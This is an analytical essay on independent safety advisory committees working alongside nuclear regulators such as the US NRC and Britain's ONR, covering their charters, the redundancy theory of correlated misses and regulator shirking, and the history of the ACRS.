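# Independent Advisory Committees Alongside Safety Regulators: Added Value and Duplication

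## What an independent safety committee is and how its powers are set

An independent safety committee, or standing committee, is a permanent group of outside experts that advises on safety but has no power to license or enforce. It usually works beside a regulator, the public body that can license, inspect, order changes or penalise. Nuclear and drug regulators have used such committees for decades, and governments working out how to oversee artificial intelligence could copy them. Supporters argue that outsiders may notice mistakes the regulator misses. Critics reply that having a second group of experts read the same file takes time and money and mostly finds what the regulator has already found. A committee's value depends largely on its charter, including who picks its members and whether anyone has to respond to its advice.

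### How an application reaches a committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear power. According to PolicyRisk's *ACRS Gears Up for Nuclear Plant Safety Review Sessions* (2025), the committee's agenda for 5–7 November 2025 included a construction permit for a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming.

The company applying, in this case TerraPower, chooses the design and the site, writes an analysis arguing that the plant will be safe, and asks the NRC for a permit. It may not build the reactor without one, and it stays responsible for the plant's safety whatever its reviewers conclude.

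The NRC's own engineers and scientists then check the analysis. They can send questions back, ask for more calculations and propose conditions. Once a plant is built, they can also inspect it and begin enforcement against its owner.

Under the ACRS's *Bylaws* (2026), a subcommittee gathers and sorts the technical material and recommends whether the matter warrants a letter. The full committee then deliberates and settles the text, normally in public session. The company and the NRC staff may see a draft, but only to identify factual errors and trade secrets, not to comment on its substance. Only the finished letter states the committee's official position, though members who disagree can append a dissent.

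That letter goes to the commissioners, who head the agency and decide on the permit. They can approve a plant that the committee has criticised. The committee cannot fine the company, halt work on the site or order the staff to redo a calculation.

The committee's review of Kemmerer was mandatory. A mandatory review is one the committee must carry out for every case of a given type. According to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the law requires the committee to report, at a minimum, on new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The Commission may also refer other questions to the committee, but these reviews are discretionary, meaning that they happen only if the committee or the regulator chooses.

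### Added value, duplication and the missing comparison

*Added value* is a safety improvement, a better decision or a gain in public confidence that would not have happened without the committee. *Duplication* is committee work that repeats the regulator's analysis without changing any finding or decision. Both definitions depend on what the regulator would have done alone.

Suppose the NRC staff find a weak valve in a reactor design, and the committee's letter then lists both the valve and a flaw in the backup power supply. The committee's work on the valve duplicates the staff's. Its finding about the power supply seems to add value, but does so only if the staff would have missed the flaw or let it pass. If a staff engineer was already drafting a question about it, the committee only changed who raised the point.

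Testimony rarely settles whether a committee adds value or duplicates work. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, excerpted in EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*, a former NRC commissioner, Jeffrey Merrifield, called the ACRS "very valuable in many cases where the commission was struggling with a technical issue". This is better evidence than general praise because he describes a Commission that was stuck and wanted a second opinion, but we can't tell from it where the Commission would otherwise have turned, perhaps to a national laboratory or back to its own staff. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, told the same hearing that NRC staff already work through many highly technical issues, though she too called the ACRS "a needed body". Duplication is therefore possible but not proven, since staff who can analyse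 any issue can still fail to spot one.

A committee's *acceptance rate*, the share of its recommendations that the recipient says it has adopted, doesn't show how much the committee adds. The rate can be high because the committee is persuasive or because it recommends what the staff had planned anyway. A low rate is ambiguous too, since the rejected advice may have been bad. Some of a committee's effect may also not appear in its letters. Staff who expect hard questions from outsiders may fix a weak analysis before the meeting, so a committee can improve the work even if it has few complaints. Staff may also be less careful because someone else will check their work, in which case the committee catches errors that its existence helped to cause.

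A committee's review can both duplicate the regulator's analysis and add value, because a review that finds nothing new may still reassure people who distrust the regulator. A single review that finds nothing also doesn't show that the practice of reviewing is useless. A fair test compares a long run of cases with the committee to a similar run without it. The main threat to the committee's performance in that comparison is *correlated misses*, the tendency of two reviewers to overlook the same hazards because they share training, data or assumptions.

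### Four things a standing committee is not

A second regulator has powers of its own. In England, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency, which covers radioactive waste and discharges, both regulate nuclear sites, and either can take action against an operator. ONR's published membership list for its advisory panel includes an Environment Agency official, who could only advise in that role even though she could regulate the industry in her agency job.

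A one-off inquiry investigates a single event and dissolves after it reports. Some inquiries can compel witnesses, which few standing committees can do. But an inquiry usually begins after the harm, whereas a standing committee can object to a design before it is built. A standing committee can also examine new disasters as they occur. The ACRS bylaws provide for subcommittees on significant safety issues and cite the Fukushima accident as an example.

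A committee member serves a fixed term and can pursue a concern that nobody commissioned. A hired auditor works under a contract to answer the client's question, and the client can hire someone else for the next job. The ACRS hires its own consultants on these terms. Their contracts specify their tasks, and they need the executive director's approval to take on a task or attend a meeting for a member.

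The operator's own safety committee is the body that most closely resembles an independent safety committee. In Britain, licence condition 13 of the standard nuclear site licence requires each operator to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the operation. A meeting needs five members present, including an independent one. The committee advises the operator's board or senior managers on matters such as safety cases and major plant modifications. The March 2026 edition of ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* also encourages it to look at staffing, outsourcing and safety culture.

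ONR treats a committee member as independent only if he or she receives no benefit from the operator beyond the committee fee. That rules out employees, directors and contractors. A retired employee without an executive role may sit, but not as the only independent member. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can require the operator to refer a particular matter to the committee, and can have a member removed. The operator must send ONR a full record within 14 days of each meeting.

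ONR also insists that the committee stay advisory. Operators should not ask it to approve or endorse anything, because this could undermine its advisory role, and it should have no direct responsibility for checking or peer-reviewing submissions. Its advice has force because of a *duty to respond*, a rule that the recipient must accept advice or give reasons for declining it. An operator that intends to reject any of the committee's advice must tell ONR as soon as practicable and explain why. To keep the number of these reports manageable, ONR counts a point as "advice" only if ignoring it could seriously harm nuclear safety or breach the licence. Lesser remarks go into the minutes, and the operator can reject them without telling ONR.

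The British arrangement includes outside members, written records and a regulator who learns of every serious disagreement. It differs from a standing committee beside a regulator because it examines only the operator's judgement, not the regulator's. If ONR sets a standard too low, a licence condition 13 committee has no brief to tell ONR so. ONR also warns inspectors in its guide that compliance with the condition does not necessarily show how effective the committee is.

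### Five charters

The terms on which these committees are set up can vary widely. Congress made the ACRS a statutory committee in 1957. ONR created the Chief Nuclear Inspector's Independent Advisory Panel in 2016, some years after Britain closed an earlier civil nuclear committee. The Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA) set up its own council, which DSA's *The Advisory Committee on Nuclear and Radiation Safety* describes as independent.

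The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board fits the pattern less neatly because it advises a department that largely regulates itself. Congress authorised the board in 1988 to watch over the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, with no outside regulator between the board and the operator. The statute describes the energy secretary "as operator and regulator" of these facilities (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

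California's Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee monitors a single power station. It was set up under a 1988 settlement on how much the station's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, would charge customers for it. The table outlines the committee's original terms, though later orders may have changed some details. A dash marks a point that DSA's public description does not specify.

| | ACRS (US) | Chief Nuclear Inspector's panel (Britain) | Norwegian committee | Defense board (US) | Diablo Canyon committee (California) |
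|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act | ONR's own decision | DSA's own decision | Atomic Energy Act, as amended in 1988 | Settlement before the state utilities commission |
| Who appoints | The Commission, for four-year terms | ONR | DSA's director general | The President, with the Senate's consent | Governor, attorney general and energy commission chair, one member each |
| Reports to | The Commission | The Chief Nuclear Inspector, who also chairs | DSA | The energy secretary | State officials and the plant's owner |
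| Agenda | Statutory reviews plus Commission requests; a designated federal officer approves each agenda | Regulatory strategy, policy and new technology | Nuclear and radiation safety, including waste and new reactors | The board, within its statutory mission | The committee, within the plant's operations |
| Access to documents | Papers in time for review; closed sessions with NRC staff on unfinished work | Papers that the secretariat sends | — | Can require reports from the department | Specified plant records and site visits |
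| Own staff | Executive director, technical and administrative staff, consultants | A secretariat | — | Technical staff | Consultants and legal counsel |
| Publication | Letters, with most meetings open | Agendas and summaries of advice | Short minutes, plus any reports | Recommendations and correspondence | Annual report and public meetings |
| Duty to respond | A 90-day reply to proposals for new rules, due to end in February 2027 | ONR undertakes to consider advice | No legal duty to follow advice | Public reply; the department may refuse | Owner's reply accompanies the annual report |

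The ACRS adopted its current bylaws on 6 March 2026, but its remit is shrinking under a 2025 presidential order. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* reports that a rule published on 17 November 2026 will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives has also passed a bill that would change the committee's role, and The Vanguard USA describes the bill as awaiting action in the Senate.

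The British panel may be dormant. ONR says the panel meets twice a year, but the latest meeting it lists was in March 2023, and the strategy in which ONR promised to consult the panel ran only to 2025. DSA updated its description of the Norwegian committee in September 2025. The defense board's statute is still in force, but most of the board's seats are empty.

### What each choice protects, and what it costs

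**Appointment.** A regulator that picks its own advisers can move quickly and knows who is competent, but it also chooses its own critics. DSA reduces this problem by recruiting abroad, and eight of the nine members it lists come from outside Norway. This makes local loyalties less likely, but it does less to stop members from overlooking the same problems, because several of the eight have spent much of their careers in nuclear regulation, in Sweden, Finland, Britain, Australia or the United States. ONR drew on a wider range of backgrounds by giving two places on its panel to people from campaign groups, alongside nuclear engineers from industry and universities.

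Reappointment matters as much as the first appointment. The law sets no limit on how many four-year terms an ACRS member can serve, so members who want another term need the goodwill of the commissioners they advise. The criteria in the bylaws sensibly include needed expertise and contribution to the committee, but they also include "professionalism", which can be interpreted broadly.

Under the law Congress wrote for the defense board, the President, rather than the energy secretary, nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party (DNFSB). This shields the members from the department they criticise, but it also leaves seats empty when politicians neglect to fill them. The chair's retirement in January 2025 left two members, one short of a quorum (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chair's term ended in October, leaving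 Patricia Lee as the only member (Nuclear News, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*, 2025). The usual stopgap is to let members serve past their terms, but the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 bars this in most cases (GAO, *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

The board's quorum rule made this worse, because the board needs three members to act, however many seats are vacant. The ACRS needs only a majority of its current members, so it can keep working as its membership shrinks. It had nine members over the past year, against a statutory maximum of 15, and the new rule sets a minimum of seven.

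**Reporting line.** The ACRS is independent of the NRC staff and reports directly to the commissioners, so the staff cannot suppress criticism of their analysis. The drawback is that commissioners sometimes have to settle a technical dispute between two groups of specialists. The British panel lacks this separation because the Chief Nuclear Inspector chairs it. From June 2021 the inspector at the time, Mark Foy, was also ONR's chief executive. Advice immediately reached the person who could act on it, and a frank private conversation may persuade someone whom a formal letter would make more resistant. But a member who thought the inspector himself was mistaken had to say so in a meeting that he ran, and had no one above him to take the concern to. The ACRS elects its chairman each year by secret ballot, and under its bylaws a chairman who strongly advocates one side of a controversial item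 is to hand that part of the meeting to the vice chairman.

Mandatory review stops a regulator from keeping awkward cases off the committee's agenda, but it also sends the committee many routine ones. Discretionary review saves that effort, but someone must judge which cases need a second look before anyone has taken it, and a regulator that has overlooked a hazard has no reason to ask for one. In Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defends a narrower remit for the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) as a way to keep scarce expertise for "novel and safety-significant issues". ACRS already works this way. Its review of proposed licensing rules covered only the "unique, novel, and noteworthy aspects" of five topics. This approach suits unfamiliar technology but is a poor way to catch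 an old assumption that everyone has stopped questioning.

The ACRS's bylaws also limit its independence in a less visible way. They forbid any meeting without a designated federal officer, who is the committee's executive director or a delegate. This officer must approve each agenda and keep discussion within the law, executive directives and Commission guidance. If the committee declines to pursue a matter and a member thinks a safety concern remains, the member may write personally to the Commission or the staff, but may not use committee resources to prepare the technical content.

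A committee that sees only finished papers learns little about what the regulator considered and rejected. The ACRS can meet NRC staff in closed session to discuss work on which the agency has not yet decided. This involves the committee early enough to be useful, but it may become attached to an analysis it helped to shape. The committee also needs its own staff, because part-time members without them depend on the regulator to tell them what deserves attention. In August 2025 the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* listed a technical branch that tracks the agency's safety reviews and supplies members with information, and a second branch for budgets, records and appointments. Such staff add payroll costs and take up more of the regulator's time.

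Volunteers cost far less. Members of the British panel are unpaid, and the secretariat sends them the relevant papers. This arrangement may be enough for two meetings a year on broad strategy, but it would hardly support a line-by-line check of a reactor's safety analysis.

Publishing a committee's letter lets outsiders see that it disagreed with the regulator, and makes the disagreement awkward to ignore. For the same reason, members may soften what they write, or the regulator may defend a position it would have dropped in private. Norway's DSA takes a middle course. It publishes short factual minutes that leave out security-sensitive and commercially confidential material, and states that they do not represent its own position. Readers can learn what the committee advised without reading the full discussion behind it.

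**Duty to respond.** A body with this duty must answer the committee's advice but still makes the decision itself. Someone has to read the advice closely enough to answer it, and others can challenge a weak reason for refusal. Responding takes staff time, and the body may be tempted to accept recommendations on paper and do little about them. Under British law, an operator that rejects its own committee's advice must explain itself to ONR, whereas ONR's published terms for its panel commit it only to considering advice "in an objective manner". The ACRS has had a narrow right to a response. It can recommend that the Commission start writing a new rule and expect a response within 90 days, but the November 2026 rule would abolish that right.

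The defense board shows how much a duty to respond can matter. The board lacks regulatory authority. Weapons Complex Monitor notes that the Energy Department must answer its recommendations publicly but does not have to follow them. The Spokesman-Review, citing the Government Accountability Office, reported that after a year without a quorum the board would be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". Because the department was already free to refuse recommendations, the chief loss is the formal recommendation and the public answer it requires. The board said that its technical staff would continue their oversight in the meantime, and Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reports that the departing acting chairman gave senior officials the power to require reports from the department. The staff can still find a hazard and describe it in a letter, but the energy secretary does not have to reply.

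## When a second reviewer reduces missed hazards in theory

### Landau's case for duplication

In his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, the political scientist Martin Landau challenged administrative reformers, who have often treated two offices doing one job as waste. He opened with an airliner whose rudder malfunctioned in flight. The pilot landed safely and later explained that he had used other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought the redundancy made it reliable.

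Landau wanted the same spare capacity in government. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) says he criticised the ideal of zero duplication between organisations, and gives the example of Pentagon planners who wanted to stop the Navy and the Air Force from each building a fighter. When nobody else covers any of an office's work, nobody is placed to notice its mistakes. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau warned that error could not be detected in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". Landau and Chisholm, in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, later called efficiency the "most pernicious doctrine" ever imposed on public administration.

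Jonathan Bendor's 1985 example of car brakes, which appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, shows the arithmetic behind this view. If one braking circuit fails one time in ten, a second independent circuit cuts the chance of total failure to one in 100, and a third cuts it to one in 1,000. Adding a mediocre part can therefore be cheaper than perfecting a good one.

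This calculation is less reliable for a safety committee than for a second braking circuit. Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and two groups of experts may well miss the same hazard. A regulator might also become less careful once a committee is reviewing the same hazards, whereas adding a second circuit doesn't weaken the first. Finally, either circuit can stop the car on its own, but a committee that spots a hazard can only advise someone else, who may ignore the advice.

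### Why separate reviewers miss the same hazards

Software engineers have studied unrelated failures most closely. They hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing each output by a vote among the versions. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently.

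Eckhardt and Lee reasoned that some inputs are harder to handle than others. When one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Failures would be independent only if every input were equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

Two similar coins illustrate the point. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. If the two sets of conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time overall. If the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses, but they do so in 26% because they share the same conditions.

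The gap can be far larger. Using a made-up but plausible spread of difficulty, Eckhardt and Lee calculated that five voting programs would fail about 100 times less often than one, compared with more than 100,000 times less often under the independence formula. It would take 17 programs instead of five to get the failure rate below one in a billion. In *When failure is an option*, Downer (2009) makes a related argument that aviation regulators reason about redundancy in a way that yields imperfect predictions of its effects in practice.

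When programs vote on an output, adding more of them makes a wrong majority more likely for any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong. Similarly, a larger committee that votes on its advice may be more likely to outvote the one member who has noticed an obscure hazard. But unlike a program, that member can keep the finding from being lost by persuading colleagues or publishing a dissent.

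Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Their result carries over to reviewers. Suppose reviewer A misses hazard x with probability a(x), and reviewer B misses it with probability b(x). If they work separately, the chance that both miss that hazard is a(x) times b(x). Averaging over all the hazards gives:

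P(both miss) = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)

E[a] and E[b] are the two reviewers' average miss rates. Cov(a, b), the covariance, measures how much the same hazards are hard for both reviewers. It is positive when A tends to miss what B misses, and negative when A is weak where B is strong. If the reviewers are interchangeable, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't fall below zero, and this is Eckhardt and Lee's pessimistic result. Reviewers who differ can do better, and might even do better than reviewers whose misses are independent.

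Experiments support the pessimism about independence, but they also show that redundancy can help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews a study in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three voting versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups did worse than some single versions, so the average gain doesn't guarantee a gain in any particular case.

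A railway signalling exercise more closely resembles two bodies reviewing the same application. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) used results from 63 computer science students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven read the code and 36 ran tests. In one program, the code readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers missed 49%. From the miss rates for each fault, the researchers calculated that one code reader and one tester together would miss about 18%, compared with 25% for two code readers. If the reader's and tester's misses were statistically independent, the pair would miss 22%.

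Readers and testers tended to miss different kinds of faults. On faults that involved labelling a train's route, readers missed 70% and testers 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. In the second program, however, their misses overlapped slightly, and the mixed pair missed a little more than it would have if the misses were independent, though still less than two readers. The students were novices working alone on planted faults, so their miss rates can't be used as estimates for nuclear engineers. But the exercise shows that researchers can measure the covariance when they already know where the faults are.

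The formula also assumes that the reviewers work separately on any given hazard. A committee that starts from the regulator's evaluation may adopt its framing, which would raise the joint miss rate above the formula's result. Or the regulator's staff may point the committee to the parts they found most doubtful, which would lower the rate. It is also not obvious which differences between people matter. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, still regarded the choice of practices as an open question in software, where experiments are much easier.

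### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, 80% of the hazards in applications are easy to spot and 20% are hard. The regulator misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 10% of all hazards.

In the same example, a committee of people with similar training also reviews the hazards. They have less time than the staff, so they miss 20% of easy hazards and 70% of hard ones, or 30% overall. The chance that both bodies miss a hazard is (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.20) + (0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70), or 5%. It would be 3% if the two bodies' misses were independent. The similar committee halves the number of missed hazards, but more than four-fifths of those that remain are hard ones.

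A complementary committee, with different strengths, misses 35% of easy hazards and only 10% of hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 30%, the same as the similar committee's, but it and the regulator together miss only 2%.

Each committee catches 70% of all hazards, but the regulator has already caught most of those. Only about 7% of the similar committee's catches are new, compared with about 11% of the complementary committee's. Both would therefore look wasteful to anyone who counted repeated findings, even though the complementary committee catches four-fifths of the hazards the regulator misses.

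The regulator could instead hire a second team of its own staff. If that team were as good as the existing one and worked independently, the two teams would together miss (0.8 × 0.05²) + (0.2 × 0.30²), or 2%. That equals the complementary committee's result and beats the similar committee's. The second team does well because the example assumes that staff are much better reviewers than part-time outsiders, and that two teams with the same managers and manuals can work independently. Still, a committee's supporters need to show that it is better than the best other use of the money, not just better than having no second review.

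### How a second check can weaken the first

So far we have assumed that the regulator works equally hard with or without a committee. Scott Sagan explained why that may be wrong in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security through common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

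*Common-cause failure* happens when one fault defeats several safeguards at once, and adding a safeguard can introduce such a fault. An extra guard who is disloyal, for example, has a weapon and knows the other guards' routines. An advisory committee poses less of this danger because it can't license anything. It can do harm if the regulator follows its bad advice, or if answering its questions takes staff away from a more serious problem, but it can't directly disable the regulator's own review.

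*Shirking* is a more serious worry. People may do less when they expect someone else to cover for them, and Japan's two-body nuclear review before the Fukushima accident may be an example. The regulator's effort on a hazard changes the outcome only if the committee would have missed that hazard, so the regulator has less reason to do well at whatever the committee does well. In the worked example, the complementary committee catches 90% of hard hazards, so the regulator's work on a hard hazard would make no difference nine times out of ten.

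That argument assumes staff care only about whether a hazard gets through. If they also fear that outsiders will expose their mistakes, a committee can make them more careful instead. Staff are more likely to shirk when the committee meets in private, when they overestimate its competence, or when a shared decision lets each body blame the other.

Oversight can also change what staff work on. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, modelled an agency whose overseer can veto new rules but can see only some of the agency's effort. Oversight could improve the rules, but it also led the agency to put too much effort into work the overseer could see and too little into work it couldn't. A standing committee has no veto, so the effect would depend on how much the decision-maker listens to it. If the effect carries over, staff might add calculations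 and pages to the file but spend less time considering what it leaves out.

*Overcompensation* means taking bigger risks because a new safeguard makes them feel acceptable. A committee would cause it only if someone relaxed a limit because the committee existed. A minister might defend a faster approval schedule by pointing to the extra review, or a company might propose a thinner safety margin. Both are plausible, but they require people to notice the extra protection and take more risk because of it, which few applicants will do when a committee meets twice a year.

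Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that an argument is consistent, but not how often people behave as it assumes. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepted that extra guards could have side effects and suggested others, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that such problems had appeared at some American plants. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that these arguments show only that managers should think carefully about how many guards to use, not that adding more would bring no substantial benefit.

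*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who decides how many agencies to assign to a task. Earlier work took the agencies' behaviour as fixed, but in this model they choose their own policies or effort and may disagree with the leader. Assigning more than one agency can help when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if one of them already shares the leader's aims, and several agencies can do worse than one if each leaves the work to the others.

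The agencies in Ting's model can all carry out the task, whereas a standing committee can only comment on it. A legislature that distrusts its regulator would therefore gain less from a committee than from a second regulator. It might still learn something useful from a critical letter by the committee, as long as the regulator hasn't filled the committee with people who share its outlook.

In the worked example, suppose the regulator relaxes and its miss rates double, to 10% of easy hazards and 60% of hard ones. With the similar committee, the joint miss rate returns to 10%, the same as when the regulator worked alone, so the whole gain is lost even though the committee still catches many hazards. With the complementary committee, the joint miss rate is 4%, still a clear improvement.

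The benefit also depends on whether the regulator acts on what the committee catches. The regulator alone, working at full effort, misses 10% of hazards. Adding the similar committee lowers this to 5%, but if the regulator acts on only half of the committee's catches, 7.5% of hazards are missed or left unaddressed. The table compares these changes.

| Hazards that get through (illustration) | Similar committee | Complementary committee |
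|---|---|---|
| Regulator keeps up its effort and acts on every catch | 5% | 2% |
| Regulator keeps up its effort and acts on half | 7.5% | 6% |
| Regulator's miss rates double; it acts on every catch | 10% | 4% |
| Regulator's miss rates double; it acts on half | 15% | 12% |

In the bottom row, where the regulator's miss rates double because it relies on the committee's advice but it acts on only half of the committee's catches, both committees leave the public worse off than no committee. Even a smaller rise in miss rates would cancel the benefit. With half of the catches acted on, a rise of one-third cancels the similar committee's benefit, and a rise of two-thirds cancels the complementary committee's.

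### Setting harm avoided against cost

A committee is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs its expense, delays and false alarms. Suppose 1,000 hazards pass through the system over many years and the regulator keeps up its effort. If the regulator acts on half of what a similar committee catches, that committee stops 25 hazards that would otherwise have got through. If the regulator acts on everything a complementary committee catches, that committee stops 80. If these drawbacks are the same for both, the average hazard would have to be more than three times as harmful to justify the similar committee as to justify the complementary one.

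Hazards differ greatly in the harm they do, so the number of findings is a poor guide to a committee's value. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini cite an analysis of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults uncovered would each have shown up only about once in 5,000 years. A committee could find many such faults and barely improve safety, or it could justify its whole budget by finding one problem with backup power. Where a single accident could be catastrophic, even a small cut in the chance of missing its cause may justify decades of uneventful meetings.

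The effects of delay are harder to estimate. Delay costs the applicant money, and it can also reduce safety if the new plant would replace a more dangerous one or the application concerns a repair. Extra layers of government can also raise companies' compliance costs directly. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found this among contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships, though the increase was not linear. Because the study covered construction partnerships rather than safety reviews, it shows that such costs exist but not how large a committee's would be.

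The formula for joint misses omits false alarms. A committee could reduce its miss rate to zero by objecting to everything, but staff would then spend their time answering objections. Comparing two committees' miss rates is fair only if they raise false alarms equally often. The table also omits false alarms, since it treats every rejected catch as a real hazard. If the regulator mostly rejects mistaken objections, its rejections save time and reduce safety only slightly.

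### What nobody has measured, and what evidence could test

Nobody appears to have measured the main inputs for a real regulator and its standing committee: their miss rates for easy and hard hazards, the covariance between them, and the change in the regulator's care when a committee is added or removed. Acceptance rates are easier to find but cannot substitute for any of these.

Hazards that both bodies miss are hard to count because they leave no record until they cause trouble. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and an analyst might try the same with two lists of findings. But if the two bodies tend to miss the same hazards, this method would underestimate how many remain. In the worked example, with 1,000 hazards, the regulator finds 900, the similar committee finds 700, and 650 appear on both lists. The method would give an estimate of about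 19 undiscovered hazards, when the true number is 50. Planting known flaws in a trial application, as in the railway exercise, would avoid this problem, although reviewers who knew it was a trial might try harder than usual.

Researchers can still test some of the theory's predictions against historical records. If a committee resembles its regulator, most of its new findings should be problems that a competent engineer could have caught with more time, while a committee with different strengths should find problems mainly in subjects where the staff are weak. In the illustration, hard hazards make up about a third of the similar committee's new catches and about two-thirds of the complementary committee's.

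If the regulator shirks because it expects the committee to catch its mistakes, its drafts should get worse on topics that the committee always reviews and improve once those topics leave the committee's agenda. If fear of embarrassment matters more, drafts should improve while the committee reviews those topics and get worse afterward, and this effect should be strongest where the committee publishes its criticism.

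Accident files can help distinguish correlated misses from ignored advice. If correlated misses are the main problem, inquiries should find that neither body had raised the hazard before the accident, whereas if the regulator is ignoring advice, they should find the warning in the committee's letters. Requiring the regulator to respond to advice could help only with ignored warnings, and it should help most when the committee is complementary. In the illustration, acting on every hazard the committee catches, instead of half of them, cuts the share of hazards that get through by 4 percentage points with the complementary committee, but by only 2.5 with the similar one.

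## What the US reactor safety committee changed

### How a secret report led to a public committee

The ACRS owes its legal status to advice that the government overrode and kept secret. Before the NRC existed, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and it appointed its own safety advisers. In 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguards Committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, who later described the committee as unpopular but necessary. In 1953 the AEC merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS.

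*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) describes how this arrangement broke down. In January 1956 a group of utilities, the Power Reactor Development Company, applied to build a sodium-cooled fast breeder reactor in Michigan. The committee told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It doubted that the company could answer its concerns before the planned start-up and recommended more experiments.

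The AEC kept the report internal, but one of its commissioners, Thomas Murray, told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy what the advisers had concluded. The AEC then offered the joint committee a copy only in confidence, and the joint committee refused it. The AEC also turned down a request from Michigan's governor. In August 1956 the AEC approved a construction permit by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting.

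The advisers had seen the hazard, and the AEC took some account of their concerns. The company agreed to run tests, and the AEC made the permit conditional on settling the open safety questions before the reactor could operate. But without the report, Congress, the governor and people living near the site could not judge whether that condition was enough.

In 1957 Congress made the ACRS a statutory committee and required it to review every application to license a commercial power reactor or a testing facility, and to publish its reports except for classified material. The AEC had objected that publication would make the advice less candid, and an insurance executive, Hubert Yount, feared that public controversy would discourage people from serving. The joint committee's staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because others could read them.

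The new duty soon led to duplication. The AEC read the law as also covering changes to existing permits and licences, so applicants had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material to the ACRS, sometimes over minor details. In 1962 Congress let the AEC choose which of these changes to refer to the ACRS. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, had wanted the ACRS to choose. He argued that if AEC staff could decide when the ACRS reviewed their work, people would question whether the ACRS was an effective check.

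### From the staff's draft to the Commission's decision

Some of the committee's effects can be traced through the documents produced during the review of a new reactor. NRC staff first draft a safety evaluation, chapter by chapter. The version they present to the committee usually has "no open items", meaning the staff consider their own questions answered. One such draft, NRC's *Engineered Safety Features*, opens with a warning that managers and lawyers have not finished reviewing it and that it is not the agency's official position.

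The case then goes to a subcommittee and to the full committee, which meets about ten times a year. If the committee's letter recommends action, the staff publish a reply explaining what they will change or why they see no need for a change. Some letters need no reply, and NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* marks these. The staff then issue their final evaluation. If they and the committee still disagree, the Commission decides.

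For decades the committee did most of this work near the end. At a public session on 5 June 2026, Commissioner Douglas Weaver, who has worked both for the NRC staff and in industry, recalled that people used to see an ACRS review as "running the gauntlet" (NRC transcript, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026).

The committee now begins its review once the NRC accepts an application. One member lists the design's unusual features, the others challenge the list, and the committee compares it informally with the staff's view before questioning the applicant. Problems are easier to fix at this stage, but it is harder to tell who deserves credit for finding them. Because the committee asks its questions before the staff have written their draft, we can't tell what the staff would have missed or accepted, as we can from a letter criticising a finished draft.

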